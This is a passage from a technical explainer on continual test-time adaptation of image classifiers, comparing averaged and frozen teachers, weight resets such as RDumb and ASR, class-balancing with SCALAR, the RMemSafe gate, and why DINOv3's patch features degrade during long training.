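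On CIFAR10-C, the ten-class version, Tent's average error was 20.7%. The averaged teacher lowered it to 18.3%, the altered copies then lowered it to 17.4%, and restoring weights lowered it to 16.2%. Wang and colleagues noticed that performance still deteriorated along the stream without restoring weights, which suggested as early as 2022 that an averaged teacher alone doesn't stop errors from accumulating.

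### A stream long enough to show collapse

Fifteen corruptions in a row turned out to be too short a test, so Press and colleagues built a longer one, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual ImageNet-C stream. Each image has two corruptions, and over successive images one gradually fades as the other grows. Some corruptions are harder than others, which would make a drop in accuracy hard to interpret. So they measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on more than 463 million corrupted images and chose sequences along which it stayed near 34%, 17% or 2%.

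Collapse here means accuracy below that of the unadapted source model. At medium difficulty, the source model scored 17.3%, and recomputing means and variances raised accuracy to 27.9%. Tent averaged 1.4% and CoTTA 7.7%, so both collapsed. On the ordinary ImageNet-C stream, CoTTA scored 34.0%, well above the source model.

### How an averaged teacher loses its anchor

The teacher's update in CoTTA is

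teacher = b × teacher + (1 − b) × student

where b is a number just below 1, usually 0.999. At b = 1 the teacher never changes, and at b = 0 it copies the student after every step. Applying the update n times gives

teacher after n updates = bⁿ × source + (1 − b) × (student n + b × student n−1 + b² × student n−2 + …)

The source model's share of the average is therefore bⁿ, which shrinks towards zero for any b below 1.

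| Updates | Source share, b = 0.999 | Source share, b = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 50,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

With 64 images per batch, a CCC run has about 117,000 updates, and by then the source share has practically vanished at either setting.

Even at a share of zero, the teacher retains much of what the source model learned, because the student whose weights it averages also began as that model. But the averaging no longer pulls the teacher back towards the source. If the student drifts steadily in one direction, the teacher moves just as fast, about 1/(1 − b) updates behind, which is 1,000 updates at b = 0.999 and 10,000 at b = 0.9999. Averaging smooths out random jitter in the student's weights, but it only delays a steady drift. The student then trains on labels that contain the delayed errors.

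### Freezing the teacher

The obvious remedy is to set b to 1, which keeps the teacher's weights at their source values. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, where they call the frozen teacher "intransigent". Its batch-normalisation layers use the means and variances of the current batch, so its predictions still adjust to each batch. The student makes the final predictions.

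The first experiment reduced two existing methods, CoTTA and AdaContrast, to a teacher, a student and a training loss. CoTTA's consistency loss trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities on a randomly altered version of the image. AdaContrast's contrastive loss uses features instead of class labels. It pulls together the features of two altered views of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs. Training changes only the part of the student that produces features, not its final classification layer.

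The source model was again a ResNet-50. The streams were a single pass through ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, and CCC at medium difficulty. The figures are the student's average accuracy over each whole stream. The row for recomputed means and variances comes from the same researchers' later tests.

| Method | ImageNet-C, once | ImageNet-C, 20 times | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
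| Recomputed means and variances, no learning | 31.4% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Consistency loss, averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency loss, frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive loss, averaged teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive loss, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

On a single pass, the choice of teacher makes little difference. With the contrastive loss, the averaged teacher is ahead by a tenth of a point. The averaged teacher's accuracy starts to fall after two or three passes, so tests of the usual length didn't reveal the problem. Averages over the whole stream also understate the fall. If accuracy on the first of the 20 passes with the consistency loss matched the single-pass result of 27.3%, it averaged about 7% over the other 19.

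The frozen teacher prevented collapse with both losses. With the consistency loss, the scores were 31.3% and 27.2%, the same as from recomputing means and variances, so the student's learning added no accuracy on these streams. The contrastive loss beat that baseline by about five points on both long streams, so with that loss the student did learn something useful.

### Results for complete methods

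Sójka and colleagues then froze the teacher in four complete methods: AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL. RoTTA keeps a memory of recent images balanced across classes, and PETAL is a variant of CoTTA that also penalises departures from the source weights. They tested each method on five long streams with two batch sizes, for a total of 40 combinations. With averaged teachers, accuracy was at least one point below the source model's in 21 combinations. With frozen teachers, this happened in three, all with batches of only ten images.

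At the usual batch size of 64, average accuracy over the five streams rose for every method:

| Method | Averaged teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 38.2% | 50.4% |
| CoTTA | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| RoTTA | 38.1% | 46.1% |
| PETAL | 41.1% | 44.5% |

A network that only recomputed its means and variances, without learning anything, averaged 46.4% accuracy over the same streams. Of the four methods with a frozen teacher, only AdaContrast did better, and a method that periodically resets the model to its source weights beat them all at 53.3%. For the other three methods, freezing the teacher mostly repaired damage caused by their own updates.

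Networks without batch-normalisation layers give a cleaner test because they have no means and variances to recompute. One of these is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Without adaptation, its accuracy at the highest severity of ImageNet-C was 39.8%. Over 20 repetitions, AdaContrast scored 33.9% with an averaged teacher and 43.5% with a frozen one. CoTTA scored 35.3% and 39.9% respectively, so freezing the teacher again prevented collapse but gave almost no improvement over the unadapted network.

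To see whether errors were accumulating, the researchers counted negative flips, the images that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model got wrong. The rate of negative flips stayed level on every benchmark with frozen teachers but rose in most experiments with averaged teachers. Both kinds of teacher often produce wrong labels, but a frozen teacher doesn't get worse as the student learns from its mistakes.

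Even with steady labels from a frozen teacher, the student can still fail if its training steps are too large. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by ten, the accuracy of RoTTA with a frozen teacher fell from 32.9% to 4.1% on repeated ImageNet-C.

### How a student can surpass a teacher that never changes

In most of the tests with complete methods, the student did better than the fixed model whose targets it learned to match, which seems odd. The two exceptions were AdaContrast on ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects) and CoTTA on CIFAR10-C. Both exceptions disappeared when the researchers used the true labels to choose the learning rate.

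They attribute the gain to showing the teacher and the student different versions of each image. The student then can't simply copy the teacher's response to one set of pixels. It has to give similar answers when the colours change or noise covers part of the picture, which a classifier of corrupted images needs to do.

A student may also learn the right label despite the teacher's mistakes if they are scattered across many classes. Suppose the teacher labels 40 of 100 pictures of foxes in fog correctly and spreads the other 60 over wolves, cats, dogs and many more classes. "Fox" is then the most common label, and a student that learns the general pattern may label most of the pictures as foxes. If the teacher labels all 60 as dogs instead, the student learns that mistake.

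The contrastive loss compares the student's features with fixed reference features from the frozen teacher, so the student has no class labels to copy. The student can make its features less sensitive to corruption, while the comparison keeps them close enough to the originals for the unchanged classification layer to work.

To separate this learning from the effect of the batch-normalisation layers, Sójka and colleagues also switched off the training steps and let the methods update only the layers' means and variances. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the full method with a frozen teacher did at least as well as the version without training steps. Learning raised AdaContrast's score on repeated ImageNet-C from 30.4% to 40.4%, but learning from a frozen teacher lowered CoTTA's score on CIFAR10-C from 79.1% to 68.3%.

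The batch-normalisation layers matter in the teacher too. When the teacher used the means and variances from its original training, average accuracy over four streams fell by 5 to 11 points, depending on the method. A completely fixed teacher would therefore have been a much worse anchor than one with fixed weights and normalisation that adjusts to each batch.

### Where freezing costs accuracy

Freezing the teacher reduced accuracy most for CoTTA on repeated ImageNet-C. With its averaged teacher, CoTTA scored 36.8% on a single pass and averaged 52.8% over 20 passes, so it kept improving as the images repeated. With a frozen teacher, it averaged 35.4%. On repeated ImageNet-R, freezing reduced CoTTA's accuracy from 50.5% to 39.5%. RoTTA and PETAL lost at most 4.5 points at this batch size, and these losses also occurred on streams where the averaged teacher hadn't collapsed.

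Freezing the teacher also helped little on short streams. In a single pass over four benchmarks, CoTTA lost between 4.5 and 13.6 points with a frozen teacher, while AdaContrast barely changed. These comparisons somewhat favour the averaged teachers, because their developers had tuned them on the same short benchmarks.

Teachers that change very slowly fall between a frozen teacher and the usual setting. The table shows average accuracy over 20 repetitions for different values of b.

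| Method and stream | b = 0.99 | b = 0.999 | b = 0.9995 | b = 0.9999 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast, CIFAR10-C | 79.3% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| CoTTA, CIFAR10-C | 14.9% | 55.9% | 68.6% | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 5.4% | 18.8% | 25.6% | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| CoTTA, ImageNet-C | 23.6% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 35.4% |

In three of the four rows, some moving teacher beats the frozen one, as one would expect if the best anchor strength is neither zero nor unlimited. But the best value depends on the method, on the data and on how long the stream lasts. For CoTTA on CIFAR10-C, b = 0.9999 is ahead of the frozen teacher by ten points over 20 repetitions. When the researchers extended the stream to 100 repetitions, its accuracy fell below the frozen teacher's. (Their appendix places this run on CIFAR10-C and their main text on ImageNet-C, and they plot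 the result without printing the figures.)

The decay formula helps to explain why a test of 20 repetitions could be misleading. One pass of CIFAR10-C takes about 2,350 updates, so at b = 0.9999 the source share is still 79% after the first pass and falls below 1% only around the twentieth. The slow teacher therefore still had an anchor for most of the shorter test, but would lose it as updates continued.

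Sójka and colleagues suspect that CoTTA would eventually collapse on ImageNet-C too, because its negative flips increased with every repetition even while its overall accuracy was high. They didn't run that stream long enough to find out. Repeating the same images 20 times may also overstate how well the fastest-learning methods would perform in use, since a camera rarely takes the same photographs again. On CCC, where the corruptions keep changing, CoTTA averaged 8.3% accuracy with its own teacher and 26.3% with a frozen one.

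One compromise is to let the teacher move at first and then freeze it. The researchers tried this with b = 0.999 for the first pass and fixed weights for the remaining 19. CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 35.4% to 45.0%, recovering more than half of the accuracy lost to freezing. On DomainNet-126, a set of paintings, sketches and clip art, the same schedule lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%. The right moment to freeze evidently differs between streams, and a developer without labels cannot find it directly.

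The teacher's speed can also depend on the data, as in *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a method for text models. It measures how far new text has shifted from all the text before it, and lets the teacher take more from the student when the shift is large. This helps the model adapt when it most needs to, but pseudo-labels are also least reliable when the shift is large. *CTTA-T* therefore adjusts uncertain predictions and discards inconsistent ones before the student learns from them.

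A frozen teacher has one more cost, which is that it preserves whatever the source model got wrong.

### Controlling the mix of classes instead

When these classifiers collapse, they often predict fewer and fewer classes. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) targets this symptom directly. Its method, SCALAR, lets the teacher keep updating but controls how its pseudo-labels are distributed over classes, by default aiming for an equal share for each class.

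A batch of eight images is too small to balance across 1,000 classes, so SCALAR stores the teacher's last 1,024 predictions in a table, with a row for each image and a column for each class. It rescales each row to add up to 1, then rescales each column to match the target total for that class. After five rounds, the rows for the current batch become training targets. The student's loss gives half its weight to these targets and half to the ordinary loss for matching the teacher.

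Suppose the teacher rates image A as 90% dog and 10% fox, and image B as 60% dog and 40% fox, so it labels both as dogs. If the target is equal numbers of dogs and foxes, rescaling changes A to 71% dog and B to 71% fox. B's label changes to fox because the teacher rated it less likely than A to be a dog. This corrects a mistake if B is a fox, but creates one if both animals are dogs.

Amar and Lindenbaum tested SCALAR mostly with ViT-B/16. Their figures are error rates and aren't comparable with those for ResNet-50 above. On the ordinary ImageNet-C stream, where all classes are equally common, SCALAR reduced the error from 38.1% to 36.1%.

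They also built harder streams in which 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images, with a different 50 for each corruption. The table shows results at three speeds of adaptation. Faster settings combine a higher learning rate with a lower b. The last column shows SCALAR when its target is the true mix of classes, which a developer would not normally know.

| Speed | b | Without SCALAR | SCALAR, equal shares | SCALAR, true shares |
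|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 86.8% | 48.1% | 46.1% |
| Medium | 0.99 | 48.3% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Low | 0.999 | 47.5% | 49.1% | 48.2% |

At high speed, two of the three runs without SCALAR collapsed, meaning their error on clean images exceeded 95% after the stream. None of the runs with SCALAR collapsed. But at b = 0.9 the teacher is barely an anchor, since it trails the student by only about ten updates. Slowing adaptation alone would have reduced the error to 47.5%, slightly better than SCALAR achieved at high speed. SCALAR was more useful at medium speed, where its error of 42.9% was lower than the unbalanced method reached at any speed. When adaptation was already slow and stable, balancing made results slightly worse.

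SCALAR doesn't need a teacher. Amar and Lindenbaum also added it to EATA, a method that minimises entropy but learns only from confident predictions that differ enough from earlier ones. In one test, the same 50 classes dominated through five passes, totalling about 446,000 images. EATA's error rose from 58.1% in the first pass to 78.6% in the fifth, but with SCALAR it stayed close to 49%. EATA normally has its own anchor, a penalty for changing important weights, but the researchers switched it off for all these experiments.

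An equal-shares target fits badly when most classes never appear. In another five-pass stream, only 50 classes occurred, and EATA's error at a cautious learning rate fell from 51.2% to 44.2%. With SCALAR, the error fell only to 48.7%, because SCALAR kept assigning probability to the 950 absent classes. When the target was the true class mix, the error fell to 42.6%.

Labels can also be balanced across classes and still all be wrong. If a classifier labelled every dog a fox and every fox a dog, and the stream contained equal numbers of each, the class totals would still be correct. A frozen teacher limits this kind of drift because its labels for individual images can't change through learning, but it can't improve along with the student as SCALAR's teacher can. Neither group compared the two anchors directly. Amar and Lindenbaum's longest stream was also only about a seventeenth as long as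 CCC, and their test on it used EATA, so it is still unknown whether balancing would keep an averaged teacher stable for as long as freezing does.

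## Returning to the original classifier, and what happens when it is wrong

A frozen teacher keeps the labels from getting worse, but errors the student has already learned stay in its weights. A reset returns the weights to their source values, which removes those errors all at once. It also removes everything useful the student has learned since deployment, and it only makes sense if the source model is worth returning to.

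### Starting again every 1,000 updates

In the 2023 paper that introduced the CCC streams, Press and colleagues also proposed RDumb, a deliberately crude remedy for collapse. RDumb adapts with the loss from ETA, which is EATA without its penalty for changing important weights. Every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images, it restores the source weights, regardless of how well the model is doing. The table gives accuracy with ResNet-50.

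| Method | ImageNet-C stream | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recomputed means and variances | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA and RDumb learn from the same loss, so the reset accounts for the almost 38-point difference at medium difficulty. EATA was the only earlier learning method in the comparison that stayed above the source model on every stream, but this did not hold for every network. With ViT-B/16 on medium CCC, EATA scored 38.5%, below the source model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. RDumb can also collapse. With a Swin transformer on the hard streams, it scored 8.0%, compared with 9.3% for the source model.

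Resets sacrifice little accuracy because ETA learns fast. On corruptions set aside for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then fell more slowly than it had risen, so a model that resets every 1,000 updates stays near its peak accuracy most of the time. Press and colleagues also argue that applying a penalty at every step slows learning, because the model then has to optimize two objectives. On the ImageNet-C stream, which is too short for ETA to collapse, EATA's penalty left it two points below ETA.

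The reset interval was chosen using four types of image corruption that the main tests don't include. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000, so resetting too often reduced accuracy more than resetting too rarely. A developer whose images change at a different pace would need labelled images to repeat this search.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how RDumb's resets affected accuracy on the hard CCC streams by comparing the ten batches before each reset with the ten after it. About 60% of resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. The other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points on average, and the model then needed 214 batches to recover, a fifth of the time until the next reset. The average reset therefore lowered accuracy by about two points at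 first, and was beneficial overall only because it prevented collapse later.

### A stronger pull as the model moves away

PeTTA avoids resets and adjusts the strength of its anchors instead. Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, start from an averaged teacher. For each class, PeTTA keeps a running average of the features of images that the model assigns to that class, and compares it with the source model's average. The result is a number γ, which is 0 if the features haven't moved and approaches 1 as they move away. Two settings depend on it:

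penalty for departing from the source weights = γ × its maximum

teacher's update rate = (1 − γ) × its maximum

A model that has moved far from the source model therefore learns more slowly and is pulled back more strongly. Another penalty, whose strength is constant, applies when the model's class probabilities differ from the source model's.

The penalty on class probabilities accounted for most of the reduction in error. Over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, the error was 93.4% with neither penalty, 92.9% with only a fixed penalty on the weights, and 68.1% with only the penalty on class probabilities. The complete method had an error of 60.5%.

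Hoang and colleagues tested PeTTA mainly on streams in which the same corruptions recur and images of one class tend to arrive together. On repeated ImageNet-C, RDumb's error was 72.8%, over 12 points higher than PeTTA's. On a CCC stream of medium difficulty, RDumb's error was 75% and PeTTA's was 64%.

Those RDumb results may not be a fair test. Hoang and colleagues say RDumb resets after every 1,000 images, but Press and colleagues reset it after every 1,000 batches of 64. If that description is accurate, the model gets about 16 updates per cycle, while ETA needs about 200 to reach its best accuracy. RDumb's 25% accuracy on medium CCC is also slightly below what Press and colleagues got by recomputing means and variances alone, as one would expect if the model hardly had time to learn.

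When Lim and colleagues ran both methods in their own code, the ranking reversed. On medium CCC, RDumb scored 39.4% and PeTTA scored 22.6%, far below the 36% that PeTTA's developers reported. A mistaken reset interval could explain RDumb's low score in the other comparison, but not PeTTA's low score in this one, so it remains unclear which method is better. PeTTA also needs statistics on the features that the source model computes from its original kind of data, and a developer may not have them. Hoang and colleagues say that their penalties can't guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

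### Resetting only when predictions narrow, and only some layers

Lim and colleagues kept the reset but changed its timing and extent. Their method, ASR (adaptive and selective reset), is an addition to other adaptation methods. It looks for the narrowing of predictions that accompanies collapse:

1. For each batch, ASR averages the model's raw class scores over all the images and turns the averages into probabilities.
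2. It calculates the negative entropy of those probabilities, called the concentration. With 1,000 classes this ranges from −6.9, when all classes are equally likely, to 0, when one class has all the probability.
3. If the concentration is higher than its own running average, ASR resets part of the network.
4. The running average then restarts at a deliberately high value, which prevents another reset until it has come down.

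A batch that really is mostly dogs can also trigger a reset. Lim and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because learning from such a batch would bias the model anyway. In one test, lowering the threshold caused more unnecessary resets, but accuracy improved.

The further the concentration exceeds its average, the more layers ASR restores, starting from the output. Resetting half of a 15-layer network restores the last eight layers. Earlier research found that wrong labels corrupt the layers near the output first, so the early layers can usually keep what they have learned.

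ASR is also meant to recover useful learning that a reset erases. It keeps an average of the adapted weights from earlier cycles and penalises the model for departing from it, with larger penalties for more important weights. This second anchor is built from the model's own past states, so it can preserve errors if resets come too late. When Lim and colleagues delayed each reset until the concentration exceeded its average by 0.01, ETA's accuracy on a repeating stream fell from 36.9% to 28.3%.

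ASR worked best with ROID, a method that Marsden, Döbler and Yang published in 2024. ROID trains the model on its own predictions with a loss similar to entropy, and after each update it mixes a small fraction of the source weights back in. The figures are accuracies on CCC with ResNet-50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
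| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The paper's headline 44% improvement on the hard streams is relative, and corresponds to the 6.8-point difference between the last two rows. Both the timing and the extent of resets mattered. On one set of streams, ROID with ASR averaged 38.3% over the three difficulties. This fell to 35.9% with a fixed interval between resets, and to 35.4% when every reset covered the whole network. The fixed interval was 20,000 updates, much longer than RDumb's, so this comparison didn't test RDumb's interval.

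Partial resets also let the model improve from one cycle to the next. Lim and colleagues repeated four difficult corruptions 20 times. With RDumb's resets, ROID's accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With ASR, its accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. About 38% of ASR's resets still lowered accuracy, but by 2.5 points on average, and the model recovered in 32 batches. Computing time rose from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds per batch with ASR.

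### Pulling towards a source that is nearly always wrong

On the hardest CCC streams, the unadapted ResNet-50 classifies about one image in 75 correctly. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that existing methods still pull the adapting model towards this source model as strongly as they would towards a good one, and calls this "blind anchoring".

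The paper describes ROID's anchor as a fixed penalty on the squared distance from the source weights, whereas Lim and colleagues describe it as averaging. The difference matters little here, because one step of plain gradient descent on such a penalty also moves each weight a fixed fraction of the way back to its source value. The paper includes ETA with ASR among the methods that anchor blindly, but ETA has no such penalty.

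A source model that predicts badly can still have good weights, so poor accuracy before adaptation is a good reason to distrust its labels but a weaker reason to distrust its weights. In the tests by Press and colleagues, recomputing the means and variances raised accuracy on the hard streams from 1.5% to 6.8% without changing any learned weights. ASR, which resets the model to those same weights, gained almost ten points on ROID.

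### A gate that depends on the source's confidence

The paper's own method, RMemSafe, builds on ROID and weakens the source's influence when the source is uncertain. It runs a frozen copy of the source model on each batch and calculates

R = max(0, 1 − normalised source entropy)

Normalising means dividing the entropy by its largest possible value, which is the logarithm of the number of classes. Suppose the garden camera photographs a fox, and the source has three classes to choose from:

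| Cat | Dog | Fox | Normalised entropy | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 98% | 1% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

R is already low in the second row, where the source is right but unsure. In the last row the source is wrong, and R is as high as in the first row.

RMemSafe trains the model on this objective:

total loss = w × (confidence loss + consistency loss) + 0.1 × class-mix loss + anchor

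The confidence loss makes the model surer of its own predictions, and the consistency loss makes it give similar answers for altered copies of an image. The class-mix loss keeps the average class probabilities in each batch close to a running average from earlier batches. R enters through the other two quantities:

w = R × agreement + (1 − R)

anchor = 2 × R × (1 + 2 × the model's entropy + divergence) × squared distance from the source weights

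Agreement is a number between 0.5 and 1 that is higher when the model and the source make similar predictions, and divergence measures how much their predictions differ. When R = 0, the anchor vanishes and w becomes 1, which leaves

total loss = confidence loss + consistency loss + 0.1 × class-mix loss

This objective doesn't refer to the source model. Its only remaining anchor is the running average of the class mix, which follows the model and can drift with it. RMemSafe proves that the source drops out and describes what is left as "non-collapsing", but the proof doesn't cover that description. The source still matters if the method uses resets, because those return the model to the source weights whatever R is.

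In practice R never reached zero. On the hard stream that the developers traced, it stayed between 0.18 and 0.37 and averaged 0.26. They conclude that the pull was 3.8 times weaker than its configured strength, but they leave out the bracketed expression, which strengthens the pull when the model is uncertain or disagrees with the source. Their figure for divergence alone implies that the pull was at most about 2.8 times weaker.

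### How much the gate contributed

The developers compared error rates on nine benchmarks, six of them from CCC. Lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50, easy | Medium | Hard | ViT-B/16, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 62.83% | 74.35% | 98.67% | 41.72% | 51.44% | 86.58% |
| ROID | 47.61% | 54.24% | 86.07% | 36.56% | 42.69% | 75.98% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 47.78% | 54.52% | 86.77% | 36.80% | 43.06% | 76.50% |
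| ROID with ASR | 46.46% | 52.80% | 84.56% | 36.47% | 41.72% | 84.04% |
| RMemSafe without resets | 46.80% | 53.73% | 86.60% | 37.37% | 43.86% | 76.36% |
| RMemSafe with ASR | 45.27% | 51.62% | 83.81% | 35.97% | 41.66% | 83.18% |

Compared with ROID and ASR, RMemSafe with ASR lowered the average error by 1.05 points on ResNet-50 and 0.48 on ViT-B/16, though the ViT-B/16 improvement is not statistically significant (p = 0.060), while the ResNet-50 one is.

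Very little of even the clear gain comes from the gate. When the developers added RMemSafe's parts to ROID and ASR one at a time on ResNet-50, the terms that R controls added about 0.04 points, and lowering the learning rate when the model is uncertain added 0.11. Combining the predictions for each image and its mirror image added the most, 0.89 points. That step involves no learning or anchoring, and it could probably help ROID with ASR just as much. Without resets, RMemSafe did worse than plain ROID on seven of the nine benchmarks.

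Changing the anchor's base strength sixteenfold moved the error on the hard ResNet-50 streams by at most 0.21 points. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* attributes this to the gate, which multiplies every setting by about 0.26. But the strongest setting is then still sixteen times the weakest. A simpler explanation is that the anchor had little effect on these streams at any strength tested. If so, blind anchoring did little damage there.

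The developers cite a second experiment as more direct evidence for the gate. They added random noise to the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier until its accuracy on clean images fell to roughly 75%, 30% and 10%, then used each damaged classifier as the source. When both methods used ASR, RMemSafe's lead over ROID grew from 0.2 to 1.2 points as the source got worse.

However, R fell only from 0.84 to 0.78. With ten classes, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing, yet the gate still treated the source as mostly reliable. The growing lead may come partly from RMemSafe's other additions, which were active throughout. The worst source was also a better starting point than its accuracy suggested, since ROID with ASR started from it and reached an error of only 27.3% on the stream with well-mixed classes.

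### Resets that made a vision transformer worse

On the hard streams with ViT-B/16, ROID did best without resets, with an error of 75.98%. Adding ASR raised its error to 84.04%, and RMemSafe with ASR was only slightly better, at 83.18%. The developers blame returning to a degraded source, but they acknowledge that source quality can't be the whole explanation, because ASR lowered ROID's error by 1.5 points with ResNet-50, a much worse source (1.3% accuracy against 13.4%). Errors also varied widely across the nine streams, from about 58% to almost 100%, and the difference between ROID and RMemSafe with ASR isn't quite significant (p = 0.052).

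Lim and colleagues had found the opposite with the same type of network. These are accuracies on hard CCC:

| Method, ViT-B/16 | Tests by Lim and colleagues | RMemSafe's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 14.8% | 13.4% |
| ROID | 14.3% | 24.0% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 25.7% | 23.5% |
| ROID with ASR | 28.1% | 16.0% |

The length of the streams may explain part of this. The RMemSafe paper reports 50,000 images per stream, against 7.5 million in a full CCC run, although its trace of one run shows 3,128 batches, which would be about 200,000 images. ROID has little time to accumulate errors on such short streams, so resets do some harm and have little to repair. This would explain why ROID did so much better in the shorter tests, but not why ASR did so much worse than RDumb's resets. The two groups also used different copies of the streams, and the RMemSafe paper attributes a gap of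 about seven points on the hard ResNet-50 results to this difference.

The developers also tried blocking any reset when R was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, the error on the hard ViT-B/16 streams fell to 76.42%. RMemSafe without any resets had an error of 76.36%, so the threshold probably worked by blocking most of them. They compared thresholds on the same streams they used for the final results, and someone running the method on new, unlabelled images couldn't choose one that way.

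### A source that is confident and wrong

Because entropy doesn't depend on which class is correct, the gate can't distinguish the first and last rows of the fox example.

The RMemSafe paper tested this weakness by applying a fixed random shuffle to the source model's 1,000 class outputs, so that its confidence in "fox" might count as confidence in "teapot". Shuffling leaves the entropy unchanged, so the source had the same R as before, but nearly all its labels were now wrong. The paper compared RMemSafe with ROID on three streams at each difficulty, using ASR in both methods.

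On ResNet-50, RMemSafe's lead shrank to 0.17 points, with an average error of 64.57% against 64.74%. On ViT-B/16, it fell behind by 1.14 points, with an average error of 54.39% against 53.25%. The developers didn't test either difference for significance because there were so few streams.

The paper credits the gate with protecting the ResNet-50 model from the false labels. R can't respond to the shuffle, so if the gate did protect the model, it was because the ResNet-50 source is already unsure about heavily corrupted images. The test was also milder than it looks, because it scrambled the source's outputs but left its weights intact, so the anchor on the weights still pulled the model towards a working classifier. The experiment didn't include a source with confidently wrong weights, which would also keep the anchor's pull strong.

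## DINOv3: fixing the relations between features and leaving the features free

A classifier that adapts after deployment can return to its source model, which was trained with human labels. A network that learns to describe images from scratch, without labels, can return only to its own earlier versions. These are worse than the later ones in most respects, so pulling the whole network back towards them would undo useful training. DINOv3, a family of vision models that Meta released in August 2025, uses an anchor to restore the one property that the early versions had and the later ones lost.

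### Learning features without labels

DINOv3 builds on DINO, a training method from 2021 in which a student learns by matching an averaged teacher. This is called self-distillation, because the teacher is a slow-moving average of the student itself. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software cuts two large crops and eight small ones from each photograph.
2. The teacher processes only the large crops, and the student processes all ten.
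3. Both networks turn each crop into probabilities over many thousands of categories. The categories have no names, and the network works out for itself what belongs in each.
4. The student's weights move so that its probabilities for one crop come closer to the teacher's for a different crop of the same photograph.

The student can give similar answers for a paw and for the whole fox by learning something about foxes, or by giving the same answer for every photograph. DINOv3 prevents the second shortcut by rescaling the teacher's answers so that every category gets about an equal share of each batch, much as SCALAR does with pseudo-labels.

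The network is a vision transformer, so it produces a feature vector (a list of features) for each patch of the image and another, called the class token, for the whole image. The whole-image features are useful for classifying photographs or finding similar ones. The patch features are useful for tasks that need an answer for each part of the image, such as segmentation (labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to), estimating depth, or following an object through a video.

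The steps above train the class token, but the patches also learn a good deal from them. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), object outlines taken from a DINO network's attention overlapped the true outlines by 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for a network trained on the same data with labels. DINOv3 also trains the patches directly with a second loss, iBOT. For this loss, DINOv3 hides between 10% and 50% of the patches in about half of the student's large crops, and the student has to predict the teacher's probabilities for the hidden patches.

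### Better at classifying, worse at segmenting

The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters and trained on 4,096 images per iteration. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) kept the learning rate constant after a warm-up so that they could continue training for as long as the results improved. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs rose throughout training, but segmentation on Pascal VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs, got worse after about 200,000 iterations and ended below its early level. Segmentation also got worse in a model with about 1.1 billion parameters, but by less.

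To find out why, the researchers chose one patch in an image and measured its cosine similarity to all the others. Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At 200,000 iterations, the similar patches formed a smooth, compact region around the chosen one. By 600,000, many unrelated patches also had high similarity to it.

Over the same period, the patches also became more similar to the class token. Patches close to the class token must also be fairly close to each other. If two patch vectors are each within 30 degrees of it, they can't be more than 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.5 even if one shows a fox and the other grass. Siméoni and colleagues concluded that the whole-image loss gradually comes to dominate the patch loss.

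The averaged teacher couldn't prevent this drift because, with b = 0.999, it trails a steadily drifting student by only about 1,000 updates, while the damage developed over hundreds of thousands.

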